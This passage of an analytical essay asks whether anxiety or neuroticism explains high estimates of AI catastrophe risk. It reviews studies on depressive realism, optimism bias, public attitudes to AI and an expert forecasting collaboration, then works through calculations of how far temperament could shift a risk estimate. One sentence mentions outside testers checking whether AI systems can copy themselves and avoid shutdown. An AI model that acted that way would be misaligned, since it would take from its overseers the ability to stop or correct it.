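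People who tend to think they have little control will look accurate on a task where they have none, whatever the reason for their belief. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) tested psychiatric patients with major depression both when they had control and when they didn't. The patients underestimated their control when they had some. When they had none, they were less likely than other people to overestimate it, but largely because they thought they were getting fewer rewards than others did. They seem to have been more pessimistic in both situations, which matched the facts only when they had no control.

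Moore and Fresco pooled 75 studies with 7,305 participants in *Depressive realism* (2012), the first meta-analysis of this research. They found that depressed people were more realistic by an average of only 0.07 standard deviations. Both groups were too positive, depressed people by 0.14 and the others by 0.29. The depressed group's advantage was larger in studies that had no objective standard of reality (0.15) than in studies that did (0.03).

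In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues registered their plans before starting, then repeated the button task with 246 online workers and 134 undergraduates. Over 40 rounds, each participant chose whether to press a button and then saw either a lightbulb or a black box. Some participants had partial control over the light. Others had no control and saw the light either a quarter or three-quarters of the time, depending on their group. The researchers asked participants about their control both during the task and at the end. They also measured overconfidence by asking participants to guess their scores on an intelligence test.

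Depressive symptoms did not make people more realistic on either task. In the online group, more depressed people overestimated their control, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers noted that anxiety might be responsible, and Moore thinks the possibility deserves further study. If it is, anxious people may sometimes be too hopeful, believing that what they do matters more than it does.

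The largest review so far, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), found the opposite of the 2012 result. Across 151 samples with 33,043 people, depressed people were slightly less accurate than non-depressed people, by 0.09 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the non-depressed person would be more accurate about 52 or 53% of the time. An average difference this small can't justify correcting anyone's estimate by much.

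Results also varied by task, which the average doesn't show. Depressed people tended to do relatively well when judging how much control they had, when analyzing complex problems, and when making judgments about themselves. They did relatively badly on simple tasks, ambiguous social information and judgments that were not about themselves. They also did relatively badly when their depression was severe.

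Estimating AI risk requires complex analysis but is mostly not a judgment about oneself, so the two findings suggest opposite conclusions. The tasks were also nothing like long-range forecasting. In one of the complex tasks, participants watched video clips and decided who was lying, according to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*. Judgments about others included recognizing emotions in audio or video clips, and only participants with severe symptoms did worse on those.

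In that university release, Lam says that people in a depressive mood can appraise their own situation more objectively, but the overall average leans the other way. Researchers' expectations may also affect the results, since Yeung and colleagues found distortion more often in studies that did not mention depressive realism.

### Are ordinary people too optimistic?

Many psychologists think that ordinary, healthy people are too optimistic. If so, an anxious person's estimates could be more accurate than a calm person's because the anxious person lacks the usual optimism. A critic who corrects anxious people's estimates toward calm people's assumes that the calm people's estimates are about right.

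The classic evidence comes from a method that Neil Weinstein introduced in 1980. Researchers ask people how likely a misfortune is to happen to them compared with the average person like them, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Some people really are at lower risk than average, but a whole population can't be, so the average answer should be zero. It is usually negative, which psychologists took as a sign of optimism.

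Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, show that people with no bias can produce this result. They imagine a population in which everyone knows their own future. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer, so 6% of this population circle +3. The other 94% know they will never get it, and circle −1 because their risk is a little below average. The average answer is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, so the population looks optimistic even though everyone is right. For the average to be zero, the people who will get cancer would have to circle nearly +16, but the scale stops at +3.

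People can look optimistic on Weinstein's measure while overestimating their own risk. Suppose a disease strikes 1% of people, and a student puts the average person's risk at 10% and her own at 6%. She thinks she is safer than average, but her estimate is six times too high. People often overestimate the chance of rare events, because a guess about a probability close to 0% has much more room to be too high than too low. Weinstein's measure would therefore be a poor way to find out whether calm people underestimate an unlikely catastrophe.

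Harris and colleagues then ran experiments without these problems. In one, 95 people looked at grids of black and white squares that represented hospital beds, with the black ones infected by a deadly virus. They estimated the chance that they, or a student called Sarah, would get an infected bed. An optimist should give a lower number for herself than for Sarah, but the participants' estimates for themselves were, if anything, slightly higher.

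In another experiment, 389 Americans used a map to estimate the chance that a container dropped from the air would land on an underground watercourse. Some read that the container held poison that would kill thousands of people. Others read that it would make the drinking water taste very slightly different. The same people estimated the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four throws of a die. Some were told that this would lose them $100, and others that it would have no consequences. Across the two problems, people gave significantly higher probabilities when the outcome was bad, although the map and the die were the same. It made no significant difference whether the bad outcome would affect them or somebody else.

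This severity effect is more relevant to AI than most research on optimism, because one of the outcomes was a disaster that kills thousands. It suggests that a terrible outcome can raise probability estimates even in people who aren't especially anxious by nature. If the effect extends to human extinction, calm people's estimates may be too high as well. But the evidence isn't entirely consistent. In two further experiments with a real £5 at stake, Harris and colleagues reported the severity effect for the first but not for the second, which had an improved method.

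Researchers have separately studied how people revise their estimates. In a task that Tali Sharot and her colleagues developed, a participant estimates the chance of a misfortune such as card fraud, learns how common it is, and then gives a second estimate. In many studies, people revised their estimates more when the true rate was lower than they expected than when it was higher. If the true rate is 30%, for example, someone who guessed 40% might drop to 32%, while someone who guessed 20% might rise only to 24%. Over time, this would make people too optimistic.

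Depressed people seem to lack this habit. *Losing the rose tinted glasses* (Korn and colleagues, 2014) reported that depressed patients' updating lacked the positive skew that healthy people show. It adds that severely depressed people often have negative biases in how they see themselves and the future. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) found the same difference for negative events. Healthy participants responded more to good news than to bad, while depressed participants responded about equally to both. Co-author Punit Shah is also a leading critic of the task, which makes the replicated finding more convincing, though it isn't necessarily evidence of optimism.

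Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that the asymmetry is a statistical artifact. Part of the problem is that the usual scoring classifies news as good or bad by comparing the true rate with a participant's estimate of their own risk. Suppose Tom thinks that 30% of people get a certain illness but that his own risk is only 10%, because he doesn't smoke. He then learns that the true rate is 20%. The task counts this as bad news because 20% is higher than his own 10%, but it is good news for Tom because the illness is rarer than he thought.

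The calculation below shows what he should do, using the odds p/(1−p) of each probability.

- Tom's odds are 0.11 and the odds he gave the average person are 0.43, so his odds are about 0.26 times the average.
- The true rate of 20% has odds of 0.25.
- His new odds should be 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.065, which is a probability of about 6%.

If Tom is perfectly rational, he therefore lowers his estimate from 10% to 6%, but the task counts this as a move in the wrong direction after bad news. If many participants are like Tom, they will look like optimists who ignore unpleasant facts. Shah and colleagues compared people's changes in their estimates with this kind of rational standard in five experiments and found no optimistic updating. They also concluded that there is not yet a fully reliable test for it.

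Defenders of the effect have replied several times. Garrett and Sharot (*Optimistic update bias holds firm*, 2017) argue that the critics' methods are flawed and that people respond more rationally to good news than to bad. Burton, Harris and colleagues (*Optimism where there is none*, 2022) reported a similar asymmetry for events that are neither good nor bad. Optimism can't explain a bias about neutral events, so the result suggested that the task itself produced the asymmetry.

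Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tried to reproduce that finding with 100 people and everyday events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They found no asymmetry, even after leaving out ambiguous cases like Tom's, which made up a quarter of the neutral trials. They also reanalyzed the data from Burton's four experiments. Using three methods, they found the effect only in the first experiment, although the combined results came close to statistical significance (p-values of 0.06 and 0.07). The critics' argument from neutral events now looks weak, but their objection to the way researchers score good and bad news doesn't depend on it.

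Optimism may also depend on circumstances. Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, tested 58 people outside the pandemic and 65 during it. The usual tendency to give good news more weight than bad disappeared during the pandemic and came back when the emergency measures ended. Different people took part at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if a visible threat can remove this optimism in ordinary people, calm people who take AI risk seriously may be less optimistic than the standard studies suggest.

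This dispute is mostly about how people estimate their own risks. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) also examined their estimates for the whole population. People again accepted good news more readily than bad, but their prior beliefs could explain this, whereas the asymmetry for their own risks was robust. So even defenders of optimistic updating offer little reason to think that calm people underestimate dangers that threaten everybody.

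### False alarms that are worth having

An anxious response can be sensible even when the danger is unlikely. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle. Manufacturers of smoke detectors accept many false alarms from burnt toast to avoid missing one fire that could kill a family. Nesse thinks natural selection shaped anxiety in a similar way, because running from a harmless rustle in the grass wasted only a little of our ancestors' energy, while ignoring a predator could be fatal.

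Suppose that responding to an alarm prevents the whole loss. Let C be the cost of responding, L the loss and p the probability that the danger is real. Responding is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as p being greater than C/L. If leaving the building costs its residents £200 in lost time and a fire with everyone inside would cost £20,000, they should leave whenever the chance of a fire is above 1%.

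Suppose that 2% of the alarms in this building are real. Over 100 alarms, the residents spend £20,000 on leaving and avoid two fires that would have cost £40,000. They come out well ahead even though 98% of the alarms were false, a higher share than the 91.4% of worries that didn't come true in LaFreniere and Newman's study. So the share of worries that don't come true can't show by itself that the worrying was a bad policy. We would also need to know how much harm the worrying did and whether it prevented anything. LaFreniere thinks his participants' worries were not worth the trouble they caused, and worry that leads to no action does harm without preventing any.

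But an alarm can be useful even when a fire is unlikely. A resident who hears the detector and concludes that the building is probably on fire is wrong, because the chance is 2%. Someone who takes strong fear as a sign that disaster is likely makes the same mistake, and Gasper and Clore's experiments suggest that people with high trait anxiety find it harder to avoid. Their fear could make them careful at the right times and still push their stated probabilities too high.

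The severity effect may be a related mistake. A person who knows that it would be worse to underestimate the chance of a poisoned water supply than to overestimate it might give a higher number to be safe. That can be a reasonable way to choose precautions, but the number is no longer what the person believes the chance to be. With AI, nobody needs to inflate the probability to argue for caution, because extinction would be such an enormous loss that a person who put the chance at only 2% could still be frightened and support expensive precautions.

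There is some direct evidence that anxiety protects people. Lee, Wadsworth and Hotopf (2006) used a survey that followed 5,362 people born in Britain in 1946. Teachers had judged how anxious the children were at 13. Marginal Revolution's *The benefits, and costs, of anxiety* (2006) reports that 0.1% of those judged anxious died in accidents before 25, compared with 0.72% of the rest. Teachers' ratings at 15 and the teenagers' own answers to a neuroticism questionnaire at 16 showed similar trends.

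The sevenfold difference is uncertain because, in a survey of this size, 0.1% of the anxious group can be no more than about five people. One or two more deaths would have changed the ratio a great deal. With the ratings made at 15, the calmer teenagers' rate of accidental death was only about 1.8 times as high. After 25, however, the anxious group had higher mortality from illness. In a passage quoted by the British Psychological Society, the researchers suggested that this may balance the earlier benefit. *Increased mortality among people with anxiety disorders*, a study of the whole Danish population, reports higher mortality among people whose anxiety had led to psychiatric treatment.

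Lee and colleagues measured survival, not probability estimates. Anxious teenagers may have stayed off motorcycles because they hated the feeling of speed, whatever they thought of the odds. If the calm teenagers believed they were less likely than the anxious ones to have a fatal accident, they were wrong. But the anxious ones could still have been badly calibrated. Fewer than one in a hundred of either group died this way, so a frightened 13-year-old who put the chance at 5% would have been much too high, though the overestimate might have made them safer.

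## Are people who rate AI risk highly more anxious than others?

More neurotic members of the public tend to view AI slightly more negatively, but the surveys that show this mostly measured worry or dislike, not estimates of probability. There is hardly any evidence about the temperament of the experts and forecasters whom critics usually have in mind. The claim that people who rate AI risk highly are more anxious than others is therefore largely untested.

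### Worry about AI among the public

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano came close to testing whether people who rate AI risk highly are more anxious. In June 2023, they asked 402 US adults about AI's effects on them personally and on society, and gave them questionnaires about personality, self-esteem, social skills and loneliness. More neurotic or lonelier people tended to view AI's large-scale impact less favorably. People who were more agreeable, felt at ease with technology or reported better social lives tended to view it more favorably.

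*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the p(doom) part of the survey included the statements "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most participants disagreed with statements like these. A tendency to worry is part of neuroticism, and someone who worries a lot is more likely to agree with almost any sentence that begins "I worry that". Some of the correlation with neuroticism therefore comes from the wording of the questions, much as the Istanbul questionnaire overlapped with symptoms of depression.

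Suppose Tomás and Ruth both put the chance of an AI takeover at 3%. Tomás thinks about it most nights and agrees with the survey's statement, while Ruth rarely thinks about it and disagrees. Tomás would get a higher "p(doom)" score on the survey even though their estimates are identical.

On the other hand, the personality test had only ten items, two for each of five traits. Such a short test measures neuroticism imprecisely, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

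The results also aren't specific to anxiety. People who felt good about themselves and their relationships liked AI more, which could mean that some people give more positive answers to all sorts of questions.

### How strong is the link with neuroticism?

Researchers in several countries have correlated neuroticism with attitudes to AI.

| Participants | Correlation with fear or negative attitudes | Correlation with acceptance or positive attitudes |
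|---|---|---|
| 367 adults in Germany | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| 879 people in China, mostly students | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| People in Japan | 0.14 | −0.17 |
| 253 medical students in China | −0.26 (probably scored in reverse) | −0.04 |
| 298 online workers in the US | Same scale for both | −0.07 |

The German adults and the larger Chinese group answered three questions: whether they feared AI, whether it would destroy humankind and whether it would eliminate many jobs. The correlation was the same in both countries, which makes it more believable. But in Germany it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of correlations tested, and in China it just missed significance once the researchers accounted for age, gender and other personality traits.

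The Japanese figures come from *GAAIS-J*, which tested a translated questionnaire about attitudes to AI. They are similar to the others, except that neuroticism was linked slightly more to a lack of enthusiasm than to negative views.

The medical students look like an exception, but this may be because of how their answers were scored. *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* reports a correlation of −0.26 between neuroticism and negative attitudes, which would mean that more neurotic students objected to AI less. But agreeable students also scored higher on negative attitudes (0.33), whereas agreeable people in other studies usually like AI more. Researchers often reverse the scoring of negative items so that a high score means fewer objections. If that happened here, more neurotic students objected to AI more, as is usual,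 and the correlation of 0.26 is the largest in the table.

In the American study, *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein and colleagues, 2024), neuroticism did not predict where people fell on a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm. Once the researchers accounted for other traits, more neurotic people were slightly more positive (a standardized weight of 0.08), but this wasn't significant either. With 298 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.04. That range includes a link as strong as the German one, so the studies don't really contradict each other.

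Stein and colleagues found clearer effects for agreeableness, which was associated with liking AI (0.29), and for a tendency to believe in conspiracies, which was associated with disliking it (−0.22). They think trust explains both, because most people can't inspect an AI system and have to decide whether to trust the companies behind it. Agreeableness also predicted less fear of AI in the larger Chinese group, where neuroticism narrowly failed to predict fear. A critic who explains views of AI by personality could therefore argue just as well that optimists are too trusting.

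A correlation of 0.14 is small. If you picked two people at random, the more neurotic one would be the more afraid of AI about 54% of the time. People whose fear of AI is two standard deviations above average, which puts them in the top 2 or 3%, would on average be only 0.28 standard deviations above average in neuroticism. That is higher than about 61% of people, so a group of very fearful people would usually include many calm ones.

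Neuroticism includes both low mood and nervousness, and low mood might matter more. Among 351 English speakers who took a personality test online, a tendency toward sadness predicted negative attitudes to AI better than tendencies toward fear or anger did. It accounted for 3.7% of the variation in attitudes, equivalent to a correlation of 0.19, and was most strongly linked to agreement that AI will destroy humankind. This fits the loneliness result and the clinical research, in which depression often had a stronger link to pessimistic forecasts than anxiety did. However, the participants had chosen to take the test, so they may not be typical.

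Other traits may be linked to beliefs about danger in particular. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that less extraverted women were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity.

Agreeing that AI will destroy humankind is closer to an AI risk estimate than worrying is, but it doesn't give a probability. Pollsters have asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. People often guess too high when they have little idea how likely something is, so the 15% may reflect how people answer such questions more than anything about AI. Still, if half the public says 15% or more, a high estimate is too common to be a sign of unusual anxiety.

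Nobody seems to have published a study that measures both trait anxiety and numerical estimates of AI risk in the same people. In a February 2026 survey, for example, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but the survey didn't cover how anxious they were.

### Experts and forecasters who could not agree

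The best evidence about why informed people disagree about AI risk comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It describes a project run in April and May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute brought together 22 people with very different estimates of the risk.

The 11 "concerned" participants were experts in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended them. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI risk. Nine of the 11 "skeptics" were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, and the other two were experts. In a larger tournament the year before, experts had also been more concerned than superforecasters.

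For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well. But the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

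The skeptics and the concerned participants understood each other's arguments, but their risk estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150, so they probably disagreed about something deeper than a few facts. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible explanation, but they mostly describe a difference in worldview. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often caused less intelligent ones to go extinct, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things.

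For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence. Wanting to agree with one's friends could have the same effect, and neither explanation requires anxiety.

Some of the skeptics were also worried. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a small chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. On a questionnaire full of "I worry that AI" statements, these skeptics might have scored close to the concerned group, even though their probabilities were much lower.

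The concerned participants did not treat every development as bad news. Six of them lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Many also said they would lower their estimates if, by 2030, outside testers had not found AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. For at least half of the group, at least one question was about as informative as a question with a 20% chance of cutting an estimate from 25% to about 6%. People who catastrophize about their jobs or their health rarely say in advance what evidence would make them less worried.

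### Neuroticism as a prior on danger

The institute summarized the project on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and one commenter there thought that personality might explain the stalemate. The two groups had similar expectations for the years up to 2030, so the cause must affect estimates for 2100 without affecting near-term forecasts much. It must also be stable, as personality is, since eight weeks of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. The commenter also argued that extinction by 2100 is such an abstract question that people have to fall back on a prior, a starting belief about how common strange and terrible events are.

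On this account, a neurotic person starts with the belief that the world is unsafe, so a story about AI killing everyone sounds less far-fetched. The commenter suspected that openness, the personality trait of being curious and receptive to new ideas, also plays a part. An open person may be more willing to take an odd argument seriously.

This argument is more careful than most versions of the charge, but the facts it explains have other explanations. A belief that the world changes slowly is also stable, and would affect estimates for 2100 more than estimates for 2030. Differences in knowledge may matter too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field's finding that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to the main AI safety arguments than others. Temperament could still play a role if anxious people are more likely to seek out those arguments, or to keep reading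 after the first alarming article.

Openness is also a poor substitute for anxiety. Someone who accepts a strange argument because they enjoy strange arguments may be making a mistake, but not because they are anxious. The evidence on openness is unclear. In the general public, openness correlates with positive attitudes toward AI, at 0.30 in Japan and 0.14 in Stein and colleagues' American sample. But it might have a different effect on people who know the arguments for catastrophe, since someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still think it could kill everyone.

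The commenter recalled a survey in which effective altruists scored about 11 for openness on a scale from 1 to 14, and less extremely on the other four main personality traits. If that is right, openness distinguishes effective altruists from other people more than neuroticism does. But the commenter was roughly estimating the figure from memory of a chart, and many effective altruists neither work on AI nor rate its risk highly. There seems to be no better personality data on AI safety researchers.

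The commenter wanted to see the participants' personality scores. But with only 11 people in each group, the comparison could easily miss any difference smaller than about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a personality trait. Even if the concerned group did score higher on anxiety, we would need to compare both groups with the general public. Superforecasters might be unusually calm, so concerned experts of average temperament could look anxious beside them.

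### Do people who fear AI fear everything?

It is easier to check whether people who are gloomy about AI are gloomy about other dangers too, as the hypothesis predicts.

Among the public, worries about AI do go together. Travis M., in Clearer Thinking's *Study Report*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 aspects of AI. These ranged from low-quality content and scams to armed drones and superintelligence. Every concern correlated positively with every other, with an average correlation of 0.48. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. (This is the same result in another form, because 16 questions with an average correlation of 0.48 will nearly always produce a factor of about that size.)

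Someone who worries about AI plagiarism is therefore also more likely to worry about superintelligence, although the two have little in common. A general tendency to worry could explain this, but so could a dislike of AI or the companies that sell it, or a tendency to pick high numbers on any scale. The study didn't measure anxiety or ask about dangers unrelated to AI, so it can't show which explanation is right.

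One of its other results doesn't look much like the clinical bias. Of the participants, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. The clinical bias is strongest for events that would happen to the anxious person. If anxiety were behind most concern about AI, we might expect more people to worry mainly about themselves. (Anxiety could still explain why some people are more concerned than others, since the comparison between self and society is an average over everyone.)

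UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes a survey of 1,409 Americans by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, in which about a third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers also asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People who thought the end was near and humans would cause it saw these risks as greater and supported more extreme action to address them. Some people therefore seem to have a dark view of the future that covers many dangers.

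The belief that the end of the world is near need not come from anxiety. Billet and colleagues present the link between apocalyptic belief and perceived risk as one of their main findings. They controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism to make sure that these did not explain their results, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Religion, age and social class helped predict what people believed about the end of the world. A person can learn at church or from the news that the end is near, and then expect trouble of every kind, without being anxious by temperament.

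Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, asks whether something similar happens among specialists. He was puzzled by a survey in which the climate experts who expected the worst damage, and had the least confidence in current efforts to prevent it, were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance to cool the planet). You might expect them to be more willing to explore other options. Heninger guesses that each expert has an overall sense of how bad things are and answers every specific question to match it.

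He suspects that many people in AI alignment do the same. He lists nine questions about AI, such as when human-level AI will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI system a set of values, and how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research. Some pairs of answers should go together, but there is no obvious reason why someone who thinks it is hard to teach values to a machine should also think it is hard to govern companies. If answers to all nine questions were correlated, a general factor of doom would be a plausible explanation.

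Heninger had no good data on alignment researchers, but he checked three pairs of questions in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and the answers didn't look correlated in any of them. One pair covered the chance of extinction through loss of control over human-level AI and the chance that such AI would arrive within ten years. He is unsure how to interpret the lack of correlation, since people without a general factor of doom may have thought carefully about each question or hardly thought about them at all.

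A general factor of doom also isn't the same as an anxious temperament. Heninger says that it could start with a person's view of one particular question, and that it feels less like an emotional response than some related biases do. For example, an engineer might conclude that AI systems are very hard to control, and then let that conclusion make them too pessimistic about laws, companies and timelines. Treating the engineer's anxiety wouldn't correct that error.

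The 22 participants in the forecasting project seem to fit Heninger's idea, but the way the organizers chose them could explain the pattern. The concerned group, chosen for its high overall estimates, was gloomier on four fairly separate questions. Its members expected AI to surpass humans sooner, thought dangerous goals would be more common in AI systems, saw fewer obstacles to an advanced AI killing everyone, and had less faith in society's response. Suppose people answer four such questions independently, with an even chance of being gloomy or hopeful on each. One person in 16 will be gloomy on all four by coincidence, and will have one of the highest overall estimates. Selecting people with high estimates will therefore produce a group that looks gloomy about everything. To test for a general factor, researchers need a sample that they haven't selected in this way.

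The project's longer-term forecasts are more useful. Participants estimated the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very unhappy. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The concerned group's odds were therefore only about 1.6 times the skeptics', compared with about 200 times for a catastrophe by 2100.

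A question about the next thousand years is at least as abstract as one about 2100, so people should rely on their general sense of danger at least as much when answering it. If the concerned group simply had a darker view of the world, the gap should have stayed large. The groups differed mostly in how soon they expected things to happen. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. The comparison is imperfect because the longer-term question also covered outcomes less severe than a permanent collapse, and the groups were small. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with neuroticism as the main cause of the disagreement.

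Nobody seems to have asked a large, unselected group of AI researchers about several kinds of catastrophe and measured their anxiety at the same time.

### High estimates as a cause of anxiety

Even a clear correlation between anxiety and high estimates of AI risk wouldn't show that the anxiety came first. Personality questionnaires ask whether a person worries a lot or is easily upset, and a few years of spending every working day on how humanity might end could change the answers. Researchers who study attitudes to AI often argue that personality traits are stable and so probably shape people's views of AI, not the other way around. That argument is reasonable for members of the public who have rarely thought about AI, but less convincing for people who do this work.

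Anxiety may also affect who enters AI safety and who stays. People prone to worry may find AI risk more gripping and be more likely to make it their career, but they may also find the work unbearable and leave. If the number of anxious people who leave exceeds the number who join, the remaining experts will be calmer than the average person who shares their estimates. A survey of AI safety researchers could then find that they are no more anxious than other people, even if anxiety had raised the estimates of many people outside the field.

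Some people with high estimates don't behave as if they are frightened. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the estimates of Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, at about 10 to 25%, and notes that they continue to develop AI. This behavior isn't a measure of temperament, and critics like Ng would point to the commercial benefits of warning about AI risk, but anxious people usually avoid what they fear.

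Several long-running household surveys measured neuroticism years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, perhaps before most people had thought about AI catastrophe. Their organizers could ask the same people for an AI risk estimate and measure their neuroticism again. If the old scores predict the risk estimates almost as well as the new scores do, temperament probably came first. If only the new scores predict them, the estimates have more likely made people anxious.

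## How far could temperament move an estimate of AI catastrophe?

If the correlations from the clinical research carried over to AI, a much more anxious temperament could roughly double a small risk estimate, but it would rarely be enough to explain the gap between an estimate of 0.5% and one of 20%. Nobody has measured this effect, so the shifts below are illustrations. They combine a correlation from studies of other dangers with the spread of estimates in surveys about AI.

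### How widely experts disagree

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In the fall of 2023, each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The table also includes the estimates that the 59 leaders in existential risk gave in February 2026.

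| Who answered | Median | Middle half of answers | Spread in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, any cause involving AI | 5% | about 1% to 20% | 2.4 |
| 661 AI researchers, humans unable to control AI | 10% | about 1% to 30% | 2.8 |
| 655 AI researchers, within 100 years | 5% | about 0.1% to 20% | 4.1 |
| 59 leaders in existential risk, by 2100 | 25% | 14% to 50% | 1.3 |

For the AI researchers, the paper gives only the width of the middle half, such as 19 percentage points in the first row. The endpoints in the table are round numbers that fit those widths.

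The last column gives the standard deviation in log-odds, not percentage points. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Doubling the odds adds about 0.7, whether the probability goes from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 33%. In a bell-shaped distribution, the middle half is 1.35 standard deviations wide. The middle half of the first row runs from 1% to 20%, or from −4.6 to −1.4 in log-odds, so its standard deviation is 3.2 / 1.35, or about 2.4.

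Expressing the effect in percentage points can give impossible results. The standard deviation of the 1,321 answers was 23 points, so a correlation of 0.3 would imply a shift of about 7 points for each standard deviation of anxiety. A typical researcher's estimate of 5% would then fall to −2% if their anxiety were one standard deviation lower.

The spread of 2.4 also fits the highest answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzed the same 1,321 answers to compare them with those of AI models, and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The distance from the median of 5% up to 70% implies a spread of 2.3. The answers of 0% don't fit, because 0% has no finite log-odds.

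The third version has such a large spread because it includes very small probabilities. Its middle half starts at about 0.1% instead of 1%, which makes it only about 0.9 percentage points wider but 2.3 wider in log-odds. A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced a similar spread, about 4. Leaving out answers of zero, the middle 90% of its estimates of extinction caused by AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.

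High estimates are not unusual among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

### From a correlation to a probability

A correlation predicts differences in standard deviations, so multiplying by the spread of the estimates gives a shift in log-odds:

expected shift in log-odds = r × s × d

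Here r is the correlation between anxiety and estimates, s is the standard deviation of the estimates in log-odds, and d is the difference in anxiety, measured in standard deviations. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by e raised to the power of the shift, and the new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

Suppose r is 0.3, a common figure for anxiety in the clinical research, and s is 2, a round number slightly below the surveyed spread. One standard deviation of anxiety then shifts the log-odds by 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.6, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.8.

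- A person at 5% has odds of 0.053. With one standard deviation more anxiety, the odds become 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%.
- A person at 20% has odds of 0.25. Taking away the same shift leaves odds of 0.137, or about 12%.
- The log-odds of 0.5% and 20% are 3.9 apart. Anxiety could explain the whole difference only if the two people were 3.9 / 0.6, or about 6.5, standard deviations apart. That is roughly the distance between the calmest and the most anxious of 1,000 people.

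With the surveyed spread of 2.4, the shift grows to 0.72, so the 5% estimate rises to about 10% and the 20% estimate falls to about 11%. Moving from 0.5% to 20% would take a difference of about 5.4 standard deviations in anxiety, roughly the distance between the calmest and the most anxious of 200 people.

The 11% is what we would expect this person to say if they were less anxious. It is not necessarily a better estimate.

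### When the critic knows only the estimate

Critics usually know a person's p(doom) but not how anxious the person is. Suppose Lena, an AI researcher, says 20%. Her estimate is 1.6 above the median in log-odds, or about 0.65 standard deviations. If the correlation between anxiety and p(doom) is 0.3, we should expect her anxiety to be only about 0.2 standard deviations above average (0.3 × 0.65), higher than about 58% of people's. Removing the effect of that much anxiety lowers her estimate from 20% to about 18%.

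This calculation uses the correlation twice, first to guess Lena's anxiety from her estimate and then to work out how much that anxiety affected the estimate. On average, anxiety therefore explains r², or 9%, of the distance between a person's estimate and the median. To subtract more than two percentage points from Lena's 20%, a critic would need evidence that she is unusually anxious.

The same reasoning applies to the forecasting project by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which the concerned group ended at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%, a gap of 5.3 in log-odds. If anxiety explained the whole gap, the concerned group would have to be about 7.4 standard deviations more anxious than the skeptics. With a correlation of 0.3, we would expect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which explains 9% of the gap. Lowering the concerned group's estimate by 9% of the log-odds gap would leave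 it at about 13%, still more than 100 times the skeptics' estimate.

### Other things that move estimates

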